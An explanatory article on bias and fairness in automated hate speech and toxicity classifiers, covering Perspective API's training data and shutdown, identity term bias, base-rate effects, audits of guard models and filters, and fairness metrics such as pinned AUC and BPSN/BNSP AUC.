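# Bias and fairness in automated classification of speech about identity groups

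## What does a hate speech classifier decide, and how is it used?

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text breaks a rule against hate speech. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because they belong to a protected group, which is a group defined by a trait that a law or policy protects, such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Social media companies and news sites use classifiers because people post far more than human moderators can read. Classifiers make more errors on posts about some groups than on posts about others. Fairness research concerns where these errors come from, how to measure them and how to reduce them.

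Three sentences about one group show the difficulty:

- "I am a gay man."
- "Gay men are vermin."
- "A stranger on the bus told me that gay men are vermin, and I'm still shaking."

A man's statement of his identity, an attack on that identity and a victim's report of the attack share many words, but only the attack is hate speech. The report mentions hateful words without asserting them, and linguists and philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention. Real systems have confused all three kinds of speech. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in early tests of Perspective API, for years the standard tool for rating online comments.

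### One post, from rule to action

Suppose the man on the bus posts his sentence on a large platform. Moderation starts with a written policy. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics but generally allows attacks on concepts and institutions. Users may repeat slurs or someone else's speech to condemn it or report on it, and may use slurs about themselves, provided their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. The bus post should stay up under this policy.

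A conventional classifier learns from example texts that annotators have labelled, not from that rule. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, obtained its labels. Paid crowd workers rated comments, including many from Wikipedia discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. The software then turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a neural network learned which combinations went with which labels. Rieder and Skop liken the result to a statistical "if-then" in which certain words or combinations raise the score. "Vermin" next to "gay men" is likely to raise it, whoever is speaking.

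The model outputs a score between 0 and 1. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, so a comment at 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one at 0.6. A score of 0.7 also does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a given site are toxic, because Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real site resembles this mix.

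Someone must therefore choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a text as a violation. Coral, a commenting system for news publishers, shipped with a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's toxicity score, while researchers have often used 0.7. If the bus post scores 0.75, it is a violation at the 0.7 threshold but not at 0.8.

Classifying a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. Platforms often use two confidence thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes platforms that sent posts to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and removed them automatically only at a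 very high one. A post below both thresholds stays up untouched. Meta orders its review queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast a post is spreading and the likelihood of a violation. It also uses reviewers' decisions to train its technology further, so a reviewer who misreads the bus post adds a wrong example to the next round of training.

Most of Meta's removals were already automatic by 2023, according to the company's *How technology detects violations* (2023). In 2026, Meta began moving more enforcement to newer AI systems. Smaller operators have used scores for milder measures than removal. The Spanish newspaper *El País* warned commenters before they posted, and a browser extension from Jigsaw let readers set how much toxicity they wanted to see. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation with Perspective, saying that such models will always make some mistakes.

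### Toxicity, hate speech and personal abuse

The label a classifier learns may not be the one its operator needs. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, so a comment can be toxic without involving any group. "This is the dumbest damn article I've ever read" may well be toxic, but it isn't hate speech. A claim that some ethnic group is unfit to vote can be hate speech even if it is politely worded.

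Personal abuse is an attack on an individual, whatever the reason. Meta handles it under a separate policy, *Bullying and harassment*, where the outcome depends on facts about the target. Private individuals get more protection than public figures, and minors get more than adults. For some kinds of abuse, Meta acts only if the targeted person reports it. Personal abuse can also be hate speech, as when a man shouts an ethnic slur at a colleague.

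Many researchers have confused these labels, using Perspective's general toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, even though Perspective also offered an "identity attack" score closer to hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores, at the best possible threshold, reached an F1 of 0.33 against human judgments of incivility. (F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that are correct; 1 is perfect.) The result was poor partly because the model was designed to measure toxicity rather than incivility.

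### The group named, the group attacked and the writer's group

A post can mention an identity group, attack one, or be written by a member of one, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a deaf woman writes, "My Muslim neighbours carried my boxes upstairs. The Dutch couple just watched, like the vermin they all are." Her post mentions Muslims and Dutch people, attacks Dutch people, and doesn't say that she is deaf.

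Software can find the groups mentioned in a text by searching for identity terms, the words that name groups. To find the group attacked, it must also interpret the sentence, for example by working out that "they" refers to the Dutch and that the insult applies to them. Writers usually don't mention their own group, though it can determine the verdict. Under Meta's rule, a slur may be acceptable when a person applies it to himself but a violation when it comes from a stranger. Perspective received only the text, with no information about the sender, the target or the preceding conversation.

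A finding that a system "is biased against Muslims" might mean that it flags harmless sentences mentioning Muslims, that it misses attacks on them, or that it removes too many posts by Muslim users. Testing each of these requires different data, and a system could do well on one and badly on another.

### Two kinds of error and the effect of rarity

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags, such as the bus post, and a false negative is a hateful text that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. The number of each also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are hateful.

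That share is small. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The table applies that rate to 100,000 posts, using invented error rates for the classifier. At the low threshold, the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. At the high threshold, it catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

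| Threshold and base rate | Hateful posts caught | False negatives | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 0.29% hateful | 232 | 58 | 1,994 | 10% |
| High threshold, 0.29% hateful | 116 | 174 | 199 | 37% |
| Low threshold, 50% hateful | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same classifier at the same threshold. It looks excellent on a test set where half the posts are hateful, but on an ordinary day's posts, nine of every ten flags are wrong. The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and the share of hateful posts it catches is called recall.

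Real systems behave much like the invented one. Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective and widely used open models and found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since superseded, reached high recall only with very low precision. Most false positives were offensive posts that did not attack a protected group. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were posts of this kind. The models also misclassified quotations of hate as hate speech.

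The same models were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% by score, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what people review first. But an earlier analysis, *HateDay* (2024), estimated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets posted in a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20–40% in most languages.

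Rarity also makes company statistics easy to misread. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of enforcement decisions on Facebook were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in an earlier quarter at less than 0.1% of all content. The figures are compatible because the first measures mistakes as a share of removals and the second as a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which was never at risk of removal. Either average could hide a far higher error rate on posts that name a particular group.

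### Kinds of system

The oldest tool is a word list, which blocks or flags any post containing a listed term. It is cheap, and anyone can inspect it. A list that includes "vermin" catches the attack on gay men, the victim's report and posts by pest controllers, but it misses every attack that contains no listed term. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, include keyword blacklists among the automated tools that platforms used for years before turning to AI around 2017.

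Classifiers trained on labelled comments, such as Perspective and its open-source relative Detoxify, weigh combinations of words. The labels determine what counts as a violation, so an operator who changes the policy needs new labels and must retrain the classifier.

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. Operators can supply their own definitions when they run guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further by reasoning over a developer's written policy to produce a label and an explanation (Neumann, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

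An operator can also give a general-purpose language model a policy prompt, which is a moderation rule written in ordinary language. One such prompt, printed in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), instructs the model to place every post in one of three categories: hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic; offensive speech, which covers profanity and insults without such an attack; and normal speech. A prompted model can still produce a numerical score. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post, and the system applies a threshold to the probability that the model assigns to "violation".

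A platform that uses a policy prompt can add an exception for people who report abuse and apply it the same day. The model may not follow it, however, and Neumann argues that a written policy alone cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, report that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for big platforms, which typically reserve such models for ambiguous cases that smaller models handle badly. An older kind of classifier therefore still checks many posts first.

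### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective, the best known of those older classifiers, grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia and a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it for free, eventually in 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. The company offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

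Researchers had come to rely on Perspective as heavily as publishers had. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other systems, 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate what language models produce. The remaining 18 were critiques.

They argue that this dependence damaged the field. Results were hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A published ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed.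 Outsiders could also measure unequal treatment but not explain it. They could show, for example, that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, but they could not trace such a disparity to the annotators, the instructions or the choice of comments, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were.

The most serious criticism is that it is circular to use the same classifier to filter a model's training text and then evaluate the model. Suppose a developer filters training text with Perspective, and Perspective wrongly scores harmless sentences about being gay as toxic. The filter deletes those sentences, so the resulting language model learns little about how gay people write about themselves. The developer then measures the model's toxicity with Perspective, and the model scores well if it avoids the subject. The evaluation doesn't reveal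 the filter's error because both use the same classifier. Google and DeepMind have reported the filtering step. The size of the overall effect is less certain, because Hartmann and colleagues inferred it from published studies and did not measure it themselves.

They also caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse. Despite its errors, Perspective was the best conventional classifier in tests by Tonneau and colleagues. The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed set of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Guard models apply whatever definition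 the prompt gives, and few people keep track of prompt versions. To preserve some continuity, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can check old results against that archive, but after December they will not be able to score new text with Perspective.

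## Why does a harmless sentence that names a group get flagged?

Early versions of the model behind Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" appeared so often in the toxic comments they had learned from. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw used a public collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to trace the error to this imbalance and test whether correcting it would help.

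A classifier has identity term bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Whether this leads to unfair treatment depends on how a site uses the classifier's scores. If the site removes every comment that scores above a threshold, it removes harmless comments by people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner while others wait longer. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may not affect any author.

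### What the training data contained

The training set held 127,820 labelled comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. To see what a classifier could learn from this, we need the reverse figure: how likely a comment is to be toxic, given that it contains the word. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other using the base rate:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

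So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The base rate of 9.6% comes from the 31,866 comments that Dixon and colleagues held back for testing. They don't give the rate for the training set, but both sets came from the same collection, and *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) lists 9.6% for an expanded version of it. About 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of them were toxic. "Black" appeared in about 770 comments, of which only about 85 were toxic. The table shows the same calculation for other terms.

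| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
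| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Dixon and colleagues rounded their frequencies, so the true figure for "gay" could be between just under half and about two-thirds, and the estimates for rare terms are even rougher. "Black" and "white" are barely above the base rate, perhaps partly because both words also name colours.

### How a word becomes a signal

A very simple classifier could treat each word as a separate piece of evidence. It would start with odds of toxicity of about 1 to 9, in line with the base rate, and multiply them by how much more common each word is in toxic comments than in harmless ones. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.23% of harmless ones, so it would multiply the odds by about 13. "Black" would multiply them by only 1.2. In "I am a gay man", the other words are presumably common in both kinds of comment, so "gay" would largely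 determine the score.

Dixon and colleagues studied a more capable model, a convolutional neural network, which can learn from sequences of words as well as single ones. In principle, it could have learned that "gay" is harmless after "I am a" and often hostile after "you're so". But training changes a network only to reduce its errors. A network that scored every comment containing "gay" as toxic would be right on about 370 comments and wrong on about 270. Those 270 comments make up only 0.2% of the training set, so the penalty for getting them wrong is small. Few of them are likely to resemble a man saying he is gay, since they come from editors discussing encyclopaedia articles. Dixon and colleagues argue that with so little data, training doesn't force the network to distinguish the uses of the word, so it overgeneralises.

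Length made the problem worse because toxic comments in the collection tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length. A five-word statement of identity therefore resembled a typical insult in both its length and its mention of a group.

This can happen even when annotators make no mistakes. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, Jigsaw audited Perspective's training data and found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that these labels were correct. The data had too few harmless comments containing those terms. The Wikipedia figures fit this explanation for "gay" but not for "black" or "muslim", which appeared mostly in harmless comments.

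In other settings, the labels also contribute. Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*, put 46 terms into 22 sentence templates typical of video game chat, such as "you must be" followed by a group. Four employees of a game company labelled 1,363 of the resulting lines, and a statistical model extended their judgments to all 16,008. The researchers then measured how much each term raised the probability of a toxic label. Terms for sexual orientation were among those that raised it most for Perspective and for ToxBuster, the company's own classifier, but they also raised it in the human-based labels, by about 28 points for "homo" and 4 for "gay". That isn't necessarily prejudice, because "you must be gay" is often an insult in a game. However, ToxBuster marked 88% of all lines as toxic, compared with 51% under the human-based labels, and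 "Muslim", "Asian" and "Mexican" strongly raised its probability of a toxic label.

### The balancing experiment

If a lack of harmless examples causes the bias, supplying them should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and found those with the most lopsided distributions. For each of these, they added harmless text containing the term until the share of toxic examples matched the rate for the whole collection. They did this separately for texts of different lengths. They added 4,620 texts in all, less than 4% of the original training set, and took them from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. In a check of 1,000 samples, 99.5% were non-toxic.

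Adding any extra data, or any polite encyclopaedic prose, might improve a model, so the researchers trained another model as a control, with 4,620 randomly chosen samples from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times, because results vary from run to run, and used two test sets. One was the held-out set of ordinary comments. The other was 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]".

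| Training data | Ordinary comments (AUC) | Template sentences (AUC) | Total gap in false positive rates | Total gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random additions | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With harmless identity examples | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. The last two columns add up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate, so lower totals mean more even treatment.

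The targeted additions reduced the total gap in false positive rates by 29%, while the random additions slightly increased it. Both models received the same amount of text from the same source, so the difference must come from the identity terms and the balancing. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. False negative rates also became more even across terms, and the model got better at separating toxic from harmless template sentences, which suggests that the harmless examples did not teach it to overlook attacks on the same groups.

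Most of the gap remained, though. The templates are also much simpler than real posts, and the method works only for terms that someone has listed. Dixon and colleagues hoped that later debiasing methods would not need a list.

### How keyword searches create the same problem

The Wikipedia imbalance reflected how people on the site used certain words. Researchers can also create an imbalance by how they collect posts. Wiegand and colleagues explain that abuse is rare, so a random sample contains very little of it. To avoid paying annotators to read thousands of harmless posts, many researchers search for words and topics that attract abuse. Their datasets then contain many abusive posts on those topics and few harmless ones.

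The most frequently used dataset of the time, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, shows the effect. It contains 16,165 tweets, 35% of them abusive, and many concern whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, which Founta and colleagues sampled almost at random, the top words were nearly all insults and profanities.

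Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 randomly chosen new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

A classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse if the term appears mostly in abusive training posts. In Warner and Hirschberg's 2012 dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occurred in abusive posts. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the most predictive words, reflecting the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a Facebook dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2018), common Arabic personal names such as Nahid correlated strongly with abuse. A classifier trained on those posts could flag a harmless comment because it addresses someone called Nahid.

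Standard tests don't reveal the fault because researchers usually train and test a classifier on different parts of the same dataset. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 of 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.53 to 0.62 on five others. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse, F1 on the original dataset fell to 0.75. A classifier could also do well by recognising one account's usual subjects, because that account had written 99% of the tweets labelled racist.

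Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, observe that researchers who search for abuse against vulnerable groups can end up with classifiers biased against those same groups. But they also report that when other researchers applied both sampling strategies to one large dataset, the source of the text affected quality more than the strategy did. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore come from the sites where people wrote the posts.

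### Evidence from newer systems

A large language model has read far more harmless writing about gay people than a network trained on 127,820 comments, so it should be less likely to treat the word "gay" as an insult. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models, now superseded, on harmless comments from news sites. Larger versions of both commercial and open models tended to flag fewer of the comments, which suggests that scale helps.

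All the models flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive words, but about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained none. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "Yes you are." toxic. Wang and colleagues also found that putting a topic cue in front of a comment changed the false positive rate, so the models had apparently learned to associate toxicity with whole subjects as well as particular words.

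To show identity term bias, a researcher must find that a model flags harmless texts about one group more often than harmless texts about others. A single wrongly flagged sentence is not enough, because the model may flag harmless texts on any subject. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless personal disclosure, but Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of all the harmless texts in the test and Mistral-7B flagged 40%.

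*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues that tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models about 34 identity groups. In the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples and wrongly flagged 508 that were not hateful, so only 15% of its flags were correct. One of the wrongly flagged samples began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the detectors did badly on this group.

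These counts deserve little weight. The problem disappeared when Becker and colleagues reran the analysis on the original study's results, and they concluded that their own choice of thresholds must have caused it. This explanation is doubtful, because Perspective's overall precision and recall were almost the same in the replication as in the original. The counts are also too high. The replication's larger dataset was designed to contain at most 486 responses per group, and only 314 about gay people remained after refusals were removed, yet Perspective supposedly flagged 595. The researchers may have sorted some samples into the wrong group. The sentence about being glad to be gay is a real false positive, but the study can't show how common such errors are.

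### Transgender people in web text

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, provide better evidence of unequal flagging. They used sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to audit three guard models and four filters used to clean training data. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual vocabulary (the Shutterstock list). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers. The table compares sentences that mention transgender people with sentences that mention cisgender (not transgender) people.

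| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Dolma showed no such gap between transgender and cisgender mentions, although it was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The gap in the guard models is therefore unlikely to come simply from the Jigsaw data.

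These flag rates may include justified flags, so they aren't false positive rates. They cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Within that set, more than three-quarters of the transgender mentions contained a term from the sexual vocabulary list. The guard models agreed with that list more than with any other filter, so they may have flagged these sentences for their sexual words rather than for the word "transgender". The audit doesn't separate these explanations.

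Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a fictional drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

Those percentages are not error rates for the web as a whole, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. The sample therefore contains fewer clear cases than ordinary text would. Two students also can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. They gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The students also weighed the harm of removing a sentence, so a decision to keep it didn't mean that it was harmless.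 For example, they would have kept an advertisement for "call girls", partly because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

If filters do remove too many harmless sentences about transgender people, they could reproduce the shortage that Dixon and colleagues found.

### Why the gap shrinks when sentences are identical

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found much less evidence of unequal false positives. They tested four language models on HateCheck, a test suite that repeats many of its sentences for seven groups and changes only the group named. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at first seemed biased because it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only the repeated sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range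 0.2 to 7.8). Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense. HateCheck includes them for only some groups, and they accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people.

Both findings can be right because people don't write the same sentences about every group. Imagine a classifier that ignores group names. It wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts that contain slurs or sexual words and 2% of other harmless posts. Suppose such words occur in 5% of harmless posts about one group and 30% of harmless posts about another. The classifier will wrongly flag 3.9% of harmless posts about the first group and 13.4% of those about the second, more than three times the rate, even though swapping the group names in a post would not change the result.

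Wang and Song also did not test the guard models or filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited, and only 96 of the sentences they could compare across all seven groups were harmless. The guard models may still react to the word "transgender" itself. Researchers could test this by giving the models pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in whether the person is transgender or cisgender.

The remedy depends on what raises the score. If the identity term itself does, developers can add harmless examples that contain it to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did. But plain sentences such as "My sister is transgender" will do little if the cause is sexual vocabulary or reclaimed slurs. The training data would then also need harmless posts that use those words, such as a transgender woman's question about sexual health.

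## How is unequal treatment measured, and can every measure be met at once?

Researchers look for unequal treatment mainly by comparing a classifier's errors on texts about different groups, or by changing the group named in a sentence and checking whether the classification changes. Error comparisons reflect everything that differs between posts about two groups, including slurs and sexual vocabulary, whereas changing only the group's name isolates the effect of that name.

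### Error rates at a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores sixteen comments, eight that mention Christians and eight that mention Muslims. These scores are invented:

| Comments that mention | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Muslims | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a system flags as toxic, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts that it misses. At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags three of the four harmless comments about Muslims and none of the harmless comments about Christians. It misses no toxic comments.

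The totals that Dixon and colleagues reported in their balancing experiment summarise such differences:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

FPR and FNR are the rates for the whole test set, and FPR(t) and FNR(t) are the rates for texts containing the identity term t. The sum covers every term tested. Both totals are zero if the classifier has the same error rates for every term, which researchers call equality of odds. In the example, the overall false positive rate is 37.5%, compared with 75% for texts that mention Muslims and 0% for texts that mention Christians, so the false positive equality difference is 37.5 + 37.5 = 75 percentage points. The false negative equality difference is zero.

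The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.78, the classifier flags no harmless comments, but it misses two of the four toxic comments about Christians. The false positive equality difference falls to zero and the false negative equality difference rises to 50 points, although the scores are the same. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which a model's two error rates were equal on ordinary comments. A site that uses a different threshold may get different gaps.

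A total also does not show whether the classifier flags a term too often or too rarely, because both errors add to it in the same way. A longer list of terms tends to produce a larger total, so two models are comparable only if researchers test them on the same list. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system that combines several kinds of input, reports the largest gap between any two groups instead of a combined score.

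Large gaps can arise by chance when a group has few test examples. Suppose a system flags 5 of 100 harmless posts about one group and 3 of 20 about another, for rates of 5% and 15%. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eight. The audit tests each pair of groups with Fisher's exact test, which calculates such probabilities. It then applies a stricter standard because, when many pairs are compared, the largest gap is likely to look meaningful by chance alone. The audit's largest gap was well over five percentage points but did not meet that standard.

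### Why good ranking within each group is not enough

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random scores would produce 0.5.

In the invented example, the four toxic and four harmless comments about Muslims form 16 pairs, and the toxic comment has the higher score in all of them. The AUC for Muslims is therefore 1, as it is for Christians. Yet no single threshold separates toxic from harmless comments in both groups. A threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment about Christians that scored 0.60 also flags the harmless comments about Muslims that scored 0.65 and 0.75. The separate AUCs don't show this because neither compares a comment about Muslims with a comment about Christians.

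Dixon and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The simulated model gave higher scores to comments containing "short", whether toxic or harmless. The AUC was 0.93 for each word separately but 0.79 for all the comments together. The lower figure indicates a problem, but not which group it affects.

Their solution was pinned AUC. To calculate it for a term, a researcher combines a sample of comments containing the term with an equally large sample of all comments, then measures the AUC of the mixture:

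Pinned AUC(t) = AUC(sample of comments containing t + equal-sized sample of all comments)

In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", so the group with the inflated scores could be identified from it. The pinned AUC equality difference is the sum of the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC, calculated in the same way as the totals for error rates.

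### How pinned AUC can understate bias

Several of the same researchers soon found a fault in pinned AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that it is a weighted average of four AUCs. Two compare toxic and harmless texts within the group and within the general sample, respectively. The third compares toxic texts from the group with harmless texts from the general sample, and the fourth compares harmless texts from the group with toxic texts from the general sample. The weights depend on how many pairs of each kind the test set contains.

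They tested the effect on template sentences, using the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. The test set had 1,514 sentences with the word "gay", half of them toxic. They deleted half of the harmless ones at random, which left 1,136 sentences, about two-thirds of them toxic. Averaged over 100 random deletions, the first version's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The model had not changed, so the increase came entirely from deleting sentences from the test set.

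The score rises because the deletion reduces the share of pairs that the model tends to get wrong, those that compare a harmless sentence about gay people with a toxic sentence from the general sample. These make up 25% of all pairs in the balanced set and about 17% after the deletion. If they accounted for the whole shortfall of 0.13 from a perfect score, the shortfall would shrink to about 0.09, which gives the observed value of 0.91.

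This fault is serious because an unusually high share of real comments about frequently attacked groups is often toxic, so pinned AUC could understate bias against the groups researchers most want to check. It remains informative when every group has the same mix of toxic and harmless texts, as in Dixon and colleagues' original templates.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting three of the component AUCs separately. They call texts that mention a group the "subgroup" and all other texts the "background". "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

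| Measure | Texts compared | What a low value indicates | Value for Muslims in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless texts about the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background texts and harmless texts about the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely | 0.81 |
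| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background texts and toxic texts about the group | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely | 1.00 |

The BPSN value comes from comparing each of the four toxic comments about Christians with each of the four harmless comments about Muslims. The toxic comment has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.81. BPSN's advantage over pinned AUC is that removing some of the harmless comments at random would make the value less precise but would not systematically raise or lower it.

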